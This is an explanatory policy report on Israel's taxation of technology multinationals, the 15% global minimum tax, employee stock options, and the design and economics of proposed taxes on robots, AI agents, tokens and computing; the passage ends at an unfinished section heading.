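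A multinational group can move technology profits out of Israel in several ways. Its Israeli subsidiary can sell the technology to the foreign parent, in which case Israel can tax the gain once but loses the later profits. The subsidiary can also keep the old patents while the parent owns the next generation of products. The profit credited to Israel would then fade as the old technology aged. Foreign companies often decide where to keep technology when they buy the Israeli start-up that owns it. Multinationals made nearly 90% of such purchases by value in 2024, according to the Israel Innovation Authority.

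AI could make the division of profit harder to agree on. When a model running in an American data centre does much of the design work, the parent company can argue that the engineers in Israel contributed less. The Tax Authority could reply that a few engineers directing powerful AI each contribute more than members of a large team did, and that a markup on their salaries no longer reflects the value of their work. Either side could be right in a given case, so the ministry's worry is plausible but hard to quantify.

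### Reduced rates and the global minimum tax

Israel's Law for the Encouragement of Capital Investments gives technology companies reduced tax rates, and many multinationals have paid between 6% and 12% under it, according to Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* (2026). The global minimum tax now limits how much the largest of them benefit.

The Knesset passed the minimum tax law in December 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% in Israel, the Tax Authority collects a top-up. For example, a company with a profit of NIS 1 billion that used to pay 6%, or NIS 60 million, now owes another NIS 90 million. This example leaves out the allowances for payroll and physical assets that international rules permit.

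Finance Ministry officials estimated in September that about 150 companies would pay, while reports in November put the number at 90 to 100, including Nvidia, Intel, Check Point, Wix and Tower. In January the ministry expected at least NIS 3 billion a year from all of them, before subtracting the cost of new incentives. Katz's figures imply far more from Nvidia alone. He calculates that each extra percentage point of tax on its profit could bring in about NIS 2.5 billion a year, so raising the rate from 6% to 15% would add some NIS 22.5 billion. The state will not receive the extra tax for 2026 until April 2028.

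The law still needs regulations before other countries will fully recognise Israel's tax. These stalled in the Knesset Finance Committee in June. Opposition members would not approve them until the government dealt with an unrelated dispute over tax relief for donations to 300 to 400 non-profit organisations. The committee was due to vote on 24 November, in a session chaired by Avisar Ben-Horin, but the outcome is unclear.

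Recognition lets companies use their Israeli tax filings in other countries and avoid paying twice. The deadline is the end of 2026. Officials expected the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the scheme, to grant recognition within weeks of the vote, though they had told Globes in September that the OECD's review takes several months. Without recognition, companies may have to set money aside for possible extra tax and warn investors about it.

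The usual argument for the top-up is that if Israel charges a multinational only 6%, another country may collect the rest of the 15% minimum, so Israel might as well have the money. That argument is weaker for groups with American parents, because in January 2026 the countries in the agreement exempted them from the rules that let one country top up the tax on profits earned in another. The exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes like Israel's, so Nvidia and Intel remain subject to the 15% minimum there. But if Israel let them pay 6%, the only tax that might recover part of the difference is the United States' own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits.

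A European group that moves its patents and the profits from them out of Israel will often face the same 15% minimum tax elsewhere. An American group may still save money by choosing a country with low taxes and no top-up tax of its own, although it would have to account for American tax on the profits and Israeli tax on the transfer.

To soften the increase, the Knesset approved tax credits for research and development in March. *Tax Newsflash* (2025), published by the law firm S. Horowitz, described a draft that offered 15% of research costs to companies in priority development areas and to certain large technology companies elsewhere, and 2% to others. Groups that spend more than NIS 1.25 billion a year on research could choose a separate scheme with higher rates. The approved credits cover research spending without an upper limit, and companies with losses can convert the credits into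 grants after several years. To qualify, a company needs revenue of more than NIS 100 million and at least 150 or 200 employees (reports differ on the minimum).

At the draft's 15% rate, the company with NIS 1 billion in profit and NIS 400 million in research costs would get NIS 60 million back. Its tax bill would be roughly NIS 90 million, compared with NIS 60 million before the minimum tax and NIS 150 million without the credit. The ministry likewise expects companies to pay more than before, even though they will get much of the extra tax back.

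The credit will do the least to retain Nvidia, the company whose profits matter most, because the credit depends on research spending and Nvidia's profit has grown much faster than any research budget could. Nvidia would need to spend NIS 150 billion a year on research in Israel for a 15% credit to cancel an extra NIS 22.5 billion in tax. The higher-rate scheme would reduce that figure, but probably not to a realistic level. The credit could do more to retain an ordinary centre, since the group loses part of it when it cuts research spending in Israel.

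### The ministry's remedies

The recommendation to keep company tax no higher than the international norm mainly concerns these large groups. It cannot mean 15% for everyone, since most Israeli companies without special status still pay 23%. For a multinational, it amounts to a promise that Israel will not go above the 15% floor because AI has made the company more profitable. The state gives up possible revenue, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the company would be to leave if its taxes rose.

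Giving companies certainty about their tax costs the state less than lowering it. The Tax Authority's draft procedure of February 2025 covers multinationals that already have research centres in Israel and those that set one up by buying an Israeli company. These companies often disagree with tax authorities about the right markup, which costs it applies to and the value of any technology they move. A dispute can arise years after the transaction, so a company may prefer a slightly higher tax that it can predict.

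AI makes it harder for the Tax Authority to offer companies certainty. If it promises to accept a fixed markup on costs, the state will find it difficult to ask for more when a centre with fewer staff starts producing more valuable research. If it keeps the option of asking for more, companies can rely less on its promise. One compromise would be to fix the markup for a few years and settle in advance how the centre should treat its spending on AI.

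The state also has to carry out its own laws reliably. The delay over the minimum tax, caused by an unrelated dispute, left companies uncertain for months about advance payments and reporting. A clear procedure for research centres would not have prevented that uncertainty.

The ministry has said little about what its team on company and patent registration will propose. The team could suggest better terms for groups that keep their technology in Israel, or simpler rules for bringing technology in from abroad. The government's 2025 economic plan already included a bill to make it easier to merge and split companies. Cutting the tax rate would no longer help the largest groups much, because the top-up tax would cancel any reduction below 15%.

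### The dispute over stock options

One group at the ministry was working on how to keep technology companies in Israel while another was considering higher taxes on their employees. Abramzon belonged to both, and he leads the wider team on employee taxation with budget commissioner Frozenfar and Tax Authority head Shay Aharonovich.

Technology companies often pay part of a salary in stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. The options vest, or become usable, after a waiting period. If a trustee holds them for 24 months after the company grants them, the employee pays 25% tax on the gain. An employee who sells earlier pays tax on the gain as if it were salary, at up to 62% including national insurance and health contributions.

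Under the proposal, employees who do not exercise their options as soon as they vest would pay 30% tax on their gain when they sell the shares, according to Globes' *Smotrich opposes plan to hike tax on tech workers' options* (12 October 2026). Suppose an employee can buy 10,000 shares at NIS 10 each, waits until they are worth NIS 110 each and then sells. The tax on the NIS 1 million gain would rise from NIS 250,000 to NIS 300,000. To keep the 25% rate, the employee would have to spend NIS 100,000 on the shares when the options vest and risk a fall in the price. That is harder at a private company, where employees may have no one to sell to.

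Officials want the change because the state needs money and because they believe the present system encourages people to put off exercising their options. Tech workers' options, excluding those in private companies, were worth about NIS 150 billion at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by Modi Shafrir of Bank Hapoalim cited in Globes. A 25% tax on that sum would come to NIS 37.5 billion. The extra five percentage points would add at most NIS 7.5 billion, and most holders would have good reason to avoid the extra tax, so the ministry stands to gain mainly by collecting the ordinary tax sooner. It can do so only if employees sell their shares as well as exercise their options.

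The second reason is fairness. Sources told Globes that options are a substitute for wages, and that someone could earn NIS 100 million from them and pay only 25% tax. This is a strong argument for reform, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI paper. If options are wages, a higher tax on them is a tax on work, which the paper advises the state to avoid. The officials' best answer is that the same package would lower income tax, so employees would pay more on shares and less on salaries.

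Smotrich rejected the idea. He wrote that it would harm the economy, that there was no need to raise taxes and that the ministry's professional staff tended to agree with him. His rejection, which press reports called a veto, had no practical effect because the team did not plan to publish its recommendations before the election two weeks later. On 22 October, Globes' *New tax plans target tech employees and pensions* (2026) still listed higher taxes on options among the main proposals, along with higher taxes on secondary deals, in which investors buy existing shares.

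The industry objects that a higher tax would badly hurt companies and workers when many people are already leaving the country. Doron Mutai, a lawyer at Pearl Cohen, called the plan a double-edged sword that could damage the engine of the economy. He also described the current rules as a mixture of two sections of law, technical regulations, unofficial guidelines and a good deal of "oral law". This suggests that clearer rules would be welcome even without a higher rate.

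An employee who lives in Israel owes the tax whether the employer is Israeli or American, so a company cannot avoid it by registering abroad. It might, however, have to pay its staff more or hire outside Israel. The plan would conflict more with the promise of certainty if the 30% rate applied to options that employees already hold, because that would change pay terms they had agreed to. If it applied only to new options, people could plan for it.

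### What decides where companies register

There is little direct evidence that tax decides where Israeli technology companies register. Finance Ministry officials point out that countries competing for the same investment have approved similar research incentives, and conclude that Israel needs its own. Those incentives show that other governments believe tax matters, but these governments may be copying one another.

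Nvidia's decision to leave Mellanox's intellectual property in Israel is consistent with the view that low tax rates attract profits. But Nvidia may also have left it there because moving the technology would have been expensive, or because the people who understood it were already there. More recently, the ministry and the Bank of Israel worried about Nvidia for reasons unrelated to tax. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials feared that a new chief executive unfriendly to Israel might scale back Nvidia's operations there, and were relieved when Jensen Huang returned to the job in November 2026.

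The case for talent is at least as strong. Cournède identifies a shortage of highly skilled workers as a problem for Israel's AI sector and recommends more investment in research and higher education. A research centre that cannot find engineers gains little from a tax advantage. War can also make managers reluctant to depend on staff in one country, and start-ups that need American investors may choose an American parent company regardless of Israel's tax rates. No known study separates the effects of these factors.

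Tax probably has the most influence on where a group holds its patents and software, because the group can move these without moving any people. Investors are likely to matter more than tax when a start-up decides where to incorporate, and skills, wages and security are likely to matter more when a multinational decides where to hire. The ministry's team on registration could therefore protect very large sums in a few cases like Nvidia's. But most research centres benefit the state mainly through the labour tax their staff pay, and a company can register in Israel while hiring elsewhere.

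The new rules make it possible to measure some of this, because groups just above €750 million in revenue face the minimum tax while similar groups just below it do not. If groups above the threshold start moving patents out of Israel more often than those below it, tax is probably the reason. If both behave alike, the ministry could worry less about the tax rate and more about engineers. The Tax Authority could start tracking transfers of intellectual property now, before the first top-up payments arrive in 2028.

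## Deciding what a tax on AI would be charged on

Companies could respond to a tax on AI itself by running their software outside Israel. They can do this without transferring a patent or relocating an engineer, and their customers may never notice. The staff paper rejects taxes on robots, AI agents and computing in one recommendation, but each tax would need its own law. Legislators would have to define what they were taxing, choose a unit to measure it in and require someone to report the amount.

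*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups possible taxes by who would pay them. Employers would pay a tax on robots, AI companies and their business customers would pay one on tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes), and data-centre operators or importers would pay one on chips. Difficulty defining what to tax has held governments back. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May that countries were eager to tax AI but did not know how. It quoted Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asking, "What counts as one robot?"

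### Robots

Engineers usually define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that can move in at least three axes. That definition covers a welding arm but not a self-service checkout, even though the checkout also replaces a worker. A tax on any machine that does work people used to do would cover tractors and dishwashers. Bastani and Waldenström (2024) argue in *AI, Automation and Taxation* that robot taxes do not belong in a well-designed tax system in the near future, partly because they require drawing lines between similar technologies.

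The simplest tax on AI would be a percentage of a machine's price. The buyer or importer would pay it once, so a 10% tax would add NIS 100,000 to the cost of a robot worth NIS 1 million. Customs officers already record the value of imported machines. However, a manufacturer could reduce the tax by selling the robot for less and charging separately for the software that controls it.

Taxing a robot's use, for example by the hour, would track its work more closely, but every factory would need a meter that inspectors trusted. An hourly tax would also charge a slow robot more than a fast one for the same job.

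The state could also charge employers for each worker a robot displaces. This charge would come closest to matching the revenue the state has lost, but officials would have to prove why each person lost the job, and an employer could blame the layoffs on the strong shekel. A new factory that opened with robots instead of welders would owe nothing, while an older one that replaced ten welders would pay for all ten.

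The factory owner pays the tax whether the factory sells in Israel or abroad. A factory that sells only in Israel, against local rivals that pay the same tax, can recover much of it by raising prices. An exporter's owners and staff bear more of the cost because the exporter cannot recover much of the tax this way.

If companies were avoiding the tax, imports of robots would fall while imports of robot parts and industrial software rose. If the tax were slowing automation, all three would grow more slowly.

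### AI agents

Software is even harder to count. A company can run one AI agent that answers 500 customers at once, or 500 copies that answer one customer each. If the state charged NIS 1,000 a year per agent, the company would owe NIS 1,000 in the first case and NIS 500,000 in the second for the same service. Agents can also start other agents that shut down after a few seconds, so lawmakers would have to decide how long an agent must exist before it counts.

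Counting tasks has the same problem, since arranging a business trip could be one task or a dozen. Counting user accounts would encourage people to share them. The usual definition of an agent could also fit an ordinary program that runs a company's payroll overnight, in many steps and unsupervised. Treating an AI system as a legal person, which is on Ramzanali's list, would still require someone to decide what counts as one system.

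Legislators could avoid counting by taxing what customers pay for agents. The software company would pay the tax and try to pass it on to customers. But many agents come as part of a larger product. If an office subscription costs NIS 100 a month and includes an agent, the seller has an incentive to value the agent at only NIS 5 to reduce the tax. The tax would also miss an agent that a bank builds for itself, because there is no sale to tax.

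If companies were avoiding a tax on agents, the number of agents or their declared price would fall while the companies' spending on computing kept rising. A workable tax on agents would probably end up as a tax on AI revenue or on computing.

### Computing

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, traces the idea of taxing computing to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a robot tax. Computing is at least physical, and companies already measure it, though in several ways.

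| Unit | Who would report it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Importers, through customs | Misses chips that Israeli companies rent abroad |
| Chip-hours | Data-centre operators | An hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one |
| Tokens | AI providers | Each company decides how to divide text into tokens |
| Electricity | Electricity suppliers | Data centres also use power for many things besides AI |

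Even opponents of AI taxes have trouble settling on a unit to tax. ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law against special taxes on AI, says that computing power can be measured by speed, memory, data throughput and energy consumption, among other things. The amount owed would depend on which measure the tax used.

Tokens have attracted the most political interest. An op-ed in The American Prospect argues that AI companies already track their customers' use for billing, so the state could tax the same units. This works for companies that sell access to a model over the internet, but less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a business that runs one on its own machines has no token bill to show the Tax Authority.

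A fixed charge per token would also become outdated quickly. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief says that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. If a million tokens cost $10, a $1 tax is 10% of the price. After one such fall, they would cost 5 cents, and the same $1 would be 2,000% of the price. The newsletter warns that revenue would collapse if the state lowered the charge along with prices, but that would happen only if use grew much more slowly than prices fell. Models also often need more tokens for Hebrew than for English, so a fixed charge could tax a letter written in Hebrew more heavily than its English translation.

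Electricity is easier to verify because the supplier already meters it, but it is a crude measure of AI. An American bill sponsored by Senator Mark Warner tries to separate AI data centres from others. According to the Tax Foundation, it covers a data centre if developing or operating AI makes up at least 20% of its use. The operator and the tax office could still disagree about whether to measure that 20% in chips, hours or electricity.

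Whatever unit the tax was charged on, a data-centre operator or AI provider would normally pay it and pass on as much as it could. Its customers would bear most of the cost if they had no alternative. If they could easily switch to a foreign data centre, the Israeli operator would have to absorb the tax or lose them. Weak tax receipts combined with fast growth in Israeli companies' payments to foreign cloud providers would be a warning that customers were switching.

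Some supporters of a compute tax want it to reduce computing as well as raise revenue. The economist Simon Johnson has called such a tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", a statement that Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes and attacks. Supporters with this aim would count a fall in computing as a success, but only if the computing did not move to another country.

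### Taxes that other countries have proposed

No country is known to have a tax specifically on robots, AI agents, tokens or computing. South Korea's 2017 tax change, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax deduction for companies that invest in automation. Participants at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in October 2026 were still debating whether to tax computing, energy or AI subscriptions, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026).

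The known formal proposals come from the United States. Leddy describes several from the summer of 2026 in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) covers one from September.

| Sponsor | What the tax would fall on | Rate | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives the higher tax | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Bill, August |
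| Sen. Mark Kelly | AI use, measured by the data it generates, plus digital advertising and excess profits | Not reported | Bill, September |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centres with over 1 megawatt of capacity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Bill, August |
| Sen. Ron Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Not reported | White paper, August |

Casar's proposal is the most fully worked out. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the starting rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less. The money would pay for a public jobs programme. In an interview on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining the token.

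At the starting rates, the token measure changes what a company owes only when its tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. A company with AI revenue of $100 million would normally owe $3 million. If it sold at a deep discount and its tokens were worth $200 million at normal prices, it would owe $4 million, assuming the law valued tokens at those prices.

According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Few employers would volunteer that this was their purpose, and one that stopped hiring and let its staff shrink over several years could plausibly deny it.

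More strangely, Kelly's bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, as the tax columnist Leahey (2026) pointed out. That is about 1,700 words of plain English text. By file size, a 3-megabyte image would count as 300 units, while a model that worked for an hour on a hard problem and gave a one-word answer would produce almost nothing to tax.

Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies the data centres it covers would use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The rate is low compared with the price of computing. If a chip draws one kilowatt and rents for $2 an hour, the tax adds one cent an hour, or half a percent. A 10% tax on the same rental would add 20 cents.

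Other American politicians have made broader or vaguer proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, that would give the government half of each company. In a separate report, he advocates excise taxes on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, has called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*.

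Some AI executives are open to the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, and Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its token use. The bills have not advanced far. Kelly's had no co-sponsors when he introduced it, and any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

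### A 10% tax on an Israeli exporter

Suppose an Israeli software exporter has revenue of NIS 100 million and spends NIS 20 million on AI and NIS 65 million on everything else. A foreign rival has the same revenue and costs but pays no AI tax. Israel taxes AI spending at 10%, Weinberg's figure, but only when the computing is located in Israel, where all of the exporter's AI runs at first. The exporter can deduct the tax from its taxable profit like any other cost.

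| NIS million a year | No AI tax | 10% tax, all computing in Israel | 10% tax, half the computing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tax | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total costs | 85 | 87 | 86 |
| Profit before company tax | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Profit margin | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| Company tax at 23% | 3.45 | 2.99 | 3.22 |
| Total revenue for the state | 3.45 | 4.99 | 4.22 |

The tax raises the exporter's costs by about 2.4% and reduces its profit by 13%. The exporter could raise its prices by 2% to recover the money, but the rival would not have to raise its own. The exporter could also dismiss four programmers who cost NIS 500,000 each. The state would then lose NIS 672,000 a year in labour taxes while they were out of work, and the programmers would bear most of the cost of a tax meant for AI.

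A tax of NIS 2 million brings the state only NIS 1.54 million, because the exporter pays less company tax. If half the computing moves abroad, the gain falls to NIS 770,000. If the data centre had been making a 20% profit on the NIS 10 million of work that left, the state would also lose NIS 460,000 in company tax, leaving a gain of NIS 310,000. If two of the data centre's employees also lost their jobs, and each had generated NIS 168,000 in labour taxes, the state would be slightly worse off than with no AI tax.

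Half is an arbitrary share. In practice, the exporter would move its computing if the foreign service cost less than 10% more, including the trouble of moving. Some work would stay because of security rules or because it needs a very fast connection.

The loss of margin, in percentage points, equals the tax rate multiplied by AI's share of revenue. The exporter, which spends 20% of its revenue on AI, would lose two points. A law firm that spends 1% would lose a tenth of a point, and an AI start-up that spends half its revenue on computing would lose five. The tax would therefore reduce margins most at the companies the ministry most wants to attract.

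A two-point loss is serious, but it would not close most healthy companies. The shekel's recent rise, which made Israeli salaries 23% more expensive in dollars, hurt exporters much more.

### Taxing where AI runs or who buys it

The exporter could avoid that tax by moving its computing, because the tax depended on where the computer was. Israel could instead tax AI bought by customers in Israel, wherever it runs. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends charging token taxes at the point of sale because this captures value where people use AI.

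| Who uses the AI, and where it runs | Tax on computing in Israel | Tax on all Israeli customers | Tax on Israeli households only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli exporter, Israeli data centre | Taxed | Taxed | Untaxed |
| Israeli exporter, American data centre | Untaxed | Taxed | Untaxed |
| Foreign company, Israeli data centre | Taxed | Untaxed | Untaxed |
| Israeli household, American data centre | Untaxed | Taxed | Taxed |

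A tax on computing in Israel would fall on foreign companies that bring business to the country, but not on Israelis who use ChatGPT. Israel buys much of its AI abroad, so it needs nearly the opposite. Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust told the IMF meeting that countries using foreign AI may be unable to tax the full value it creates. His organisation modelled the effect on OECD countries if AI displaced 30% of workers over ten years. Government revenue fell by 3–4%, or by about 8% when income and profits also moved abroad. The 30% is an assumption, but the difference between the two results shows how much revenue can depend on where companies book their profits.

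A tax on all Israeli customers would keep the whole NIS 20 million in the tax base even if the exporter moved half its computing. Large foreign providers would have to register with the Tax Authority and add the tax to their bills, or business customers would have to declare their purchases themselves.

Companies would still find ways to avoid the tax. A multinational could have its American parent buy the AI and send only the results to Israel. The parent would have another reason to do this if the Israeli centre works on a cost-plus basis, because it would otherwise reimburse the tax and pay a markup on it. A smaller company could rent ordinary computing abroad and run an open-weight model on it, so that no invoice mentioned AI.

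The main problem remains, because the exporter would pay NIS 2 million and its foreign rival would pay nothing. Exempting business customers would solve this but leave a much smaller tax, paid mostly by households.

### How the tax builds up along a supply chain

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support that exemption in *The future of tax policy*. They accept taxes on tokens, AI services and robot services sold to consumers, but oppose taxes on robots and computing themselves. They want transactions between businesses left out, partly because a tax on business purchases builds up each time one company sells to another.

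Suppose a data centre sells computing to an AI company, the AI company sells a service to a software firm, and the software firm sells a product to a household. Each company adds NIS 100 of its own work and profit, and the state taxes every sale at 10%.

| Stage | Price before tax (NIS) | Tax at 10% on each sale (NIS) | Paid to the state under a 10% VAT (NIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 100 | 10 | 10 |
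| AI company | 210 | 21 | 10 |
| Software firm | 331 | 33.10 | 10 |
| Total tax | | 64.10 | 30 |

The AI company's price before tax is NIS 210 because it paid NIS 110 for computing and cannot reclaim the NIS 10 of tax included in that amount. The next company then pays tax on that tax. By the end, the 10% tax has taken more than 21% of the NIS 300 that the three companies produced.

Under VAT, the AI company charges NIS 20 in tax, reclaims the NIS 10 it paid and sends the rest to the state, so the total tax stays at 10% no matter how many companies are involved.

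The build-up of tax also favours large groups. If one corporation owned the data centre, the model and the software, it would make only the final sale and owe NIS 30. An Israeli start-up that buys computing from one company and a model from another would compete against American groups that own all three.

The difference is even larger for an exporter. Under VAT, the software firm charges a foreign customer no tax and reclaims the tax it has paid, so the export price includes no VAT. If the state waived the 10% tax on the final sale but not on the earlier ones, NIS 31 of that tax would remain in the export price.

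Casar's bill could run into the same difficulty. It covers companies that develop foundation models (the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products) and companies that sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*. It would need a rule to avoid taxing the same tokens twice on their way to a customer.

### How far the ministry's reasons apply

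The ministry's first objection is that a dedicated tax would harm the industries that drive growth. This is a good argument against taxing business inputs in any country. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. The argument does not apply to a tax on households' AI subscriptions, which would not raise the cost of production.

The second objection is that the tax would slow technological development. A heavy American tax might affect how quickly AI advances worldwide, but an Israeli one would barely do so, because American and Chinese companies control most of the leading technology. An Israeli tax would mainly affect how much of the work happens in Israel and how soon Israeli businesses adopt the results.

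The objection that a tax would keep Israeli AI companies from starting up or expanding depends more than the others on Israel being small and selling abroad. Israeli exporters compete with untaxed rivals in nearly every market, have few customers at home who could absorb the cost, and can register in other countries. In a country with a large home market, a tax on AI bought by local customers would apply to domestic and foreign sellers alike.

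Writers at the Tax Foundation, an American research group, warned that proposals to reduce tax breaks for data centres could drive investment overseas, Leddy reports. The United States is large enough to lose part of its tax base and still raise a good deal from the rest, but Israel is less able to absorb such a loss.

The ministry therefore has good reason to reject taxes on computing located in Israel and on robots and agents that businesses use. Lior's account of the paper gives no figures for the paper's claim that the damage would far exceed the benefit, and the claim goes too far when applied to a tax on consumers alone. The ministry also wants to collect VAT on digital services from abroad. If that covers AI subscriptions, Israel will tax households' use of AI at 18% even without a separate AI tax.

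The ministry's position could also change if other countries taxed AI first. The paper recommends that Israel adapt its tax system in cooperation with international changes. If the United States taxed its AI companies on sales to customers everywhere, Israeli exporters would bear part of the tax through higher prices, and the US government would collect the revenue. An agreement to tax AI where customers use it could give Israel some of that revenue, and the exporters' competitors in other signatory countries would be taxed on the same terms.

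## Weighing the economic case for and against taxing AI

Even a tax on AI that companies could not avoid might be a bad idea. Many economists would oppose it because of a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. According to the theorem, a government should not tax the inputs of production, even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort people's behavior.

### The case against taxing inputs

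An input is anything a company buys to make something else, such as steel, a robot or an AI subscription. Suppose a factory can do a job with a robot that costs NIS 400,000 a year, or with workers who cost NIS 500,000 a year and could produce NIS 500,000 worth of something else elsewhere. Without a tax, the factory chooses the robot and the workers produce that something else. With a tax of NIS 150,000 a year on the robot, the factory keeps the workers. The country is NIS 100,000 a year poorer, and the state collects nothing because the factory never buys the robot.

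The workers may still lose by changing jobs, but the state can help them more cheaply by letting the factory buy the robot, taxing what the owners spend out of the NIS 100,000 they save, and giving the revenue to the workers. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, in general, taxing what households buy and sell can achieve any redistribution that taxing inputs can, at lower cost.

The theorem depends on conditions that no country fully meets. Companies must compete with one another, and the state must be able to tax away any profit beyond the normal return on capital. Production must not harm bystanders. The workers in the example must also find new jobs, because a robot that only puts them out of work leaves the country poorer by the robot's cost.

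The most demanding condition, which Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, is that the state must be able to tax each kind of work at its own rate. For example, it would have to charge a bookkeeper and a nurse different income tax on the same salary because software can replace the bookkeeper but not the nurse. Real income taxes depend mainly on how much people earn, not on their occupation.

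A robot tax is not justified just because this condition fails. If workers differed only in how much they produced, and any worker could replace any other, a tax on robots would not change the ratio of high to low wages. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that the state should still not tax inputs in that case. A robot tax makes sense only if robots hurt some kinds of worker more than others.

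### Models that justify a robot tax

Rebelo and his co-authors model that situation. Routine workers do jobs that robots can take over, while non-routine workers, such as engineers, become more productive as robots get cheaper. The state wants to support routine workers but sees only people's incomes, so it cannot stop an engineer from working a few hours a week, reporting a low income and collecting the same support.

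A robot tax could let the state support low earners more generously by narrowing the wage gap, which makes it less tempting for high earners to work less and collect that support. For example, if a routine worker earns NIS 50 an hour and an engineer NIS 200, the routine worker makes NIS 8,000 in a 160-hour month, and the engineer can match that in 40 hours. If the tax narrows the gap to NIS 60 and NIS 180, the routine worker makes NIS 9,600, and the engineer needs about 53 hours to match it.

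Rebelo and colleagues calculate that the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third, and zero after that. They estimate that the American system already taxed robots at an effective rate of 1.8% after a 2017 reform. The tax is meant to help people who are too far into their careers to change occupation, so it ends when they retire. If it continued, it would make routine work more attractive to young people and discourage them from learning other skills.

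A temporary tax works only if the government keeps its promise to end it. In the model, the government would gain at every later date by breaking that promise and taxing robots again, because by then another generation has chosen jobs it cannot leave. Israel's ministry wants to offer companies certainty, but few would believe that a new tax would end on schedule.

The model does not support the ministry's worry about revenue. Bill Gates wanted a robot tax to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay, but in the model automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), written about South Korea, similarly argues that the effect on most countries' budgets should be small if domestic companies and consumers keep most of the productivity gains. Israeli companies and consumers often will not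 keep them, because a cost-plus research centre passes its savings to a foreign parent and an exporter may pass them to customers abroad.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, arrive at a similar tax without modelling which tasks robots do. Their formula needs only quantities that economists can measure. In simplified form, it adds up the following for every level of pay:

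Robot tax = T × (E ÷ R) × H × G

T is the income tax rate on an extra shekel of pay, E is the total earnings of people at that pay level, and R is the economy's total spending on robots. H measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay. G measures how much adding robots widens the gaps between pay levels. If robots changed everyone's pay by the same percentage, G would be zero, and so would the robot tax.

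Costinot and Werning took G from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's research on the United States between 1990 and 2007. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4%, and that each robot in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers.

The April 2022 draft put the best tax at 3.8% to 6.4% of a robot's value, but the published version lowered the range to between 1% and 3.7%. On a robot worth NIS 1 million, the published range would mean a tax of NIS 10,000 to NIS 37,000. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

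The estimated tax on a technology depends as much on how much companies spend on it as on how it affects pay. Chinese imports widened American pay gaps about as much as robots did, but the country spent roughly nine times as much on the imports, so the draft's main estimate for a tariff is only 0.07%. By the same arithmetic, if AI widened pay gaps as much as robots did and companies spent ten times as much on it, the tax on AI would be a tenth of the tax on robots.

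The benefits of taxing machines are also small. In Costinot and Werning's simulations, the best tax on machines stays below 6% even for a government that cares only about the poorest, as long as it can also set income tax freely. If income tax is fixed at the wrong level, the best policy ranges from an 11% subsidy to a 126% tax, depending on how much the government wants to redistribute. Even then, the gain from the tax or subsidy is tiny compared with the gain from reforming income tax.

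Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, likewise finds almost no extra gain from taxing robots differently from other equipment. But Costinot and Werning's tax falls as robots get cheaper, because each additional robot matters less, whereas Thuemmel would subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. One reason the best policy can change is that a robot tax protects routine workers in the middle of the pay scale, which narrows the gap between them and top earners but can widen the gap between them and manual workers, such as cleaners, at the bottom.

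These results concern robots that mainly replace people in routine jobs. AI agents may instead replace well-paid programmers. If AI lowers high salaries relative to low ones, G becomes negative, and Costinot and Werning's formula yields a subsidy. Debowy and colleagues expect pay in Israel to rise for both the least and the most educated workers, so it is unclear whether the formula would yield a tax or a subsidy there.

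### Whether the tax system already favours machines

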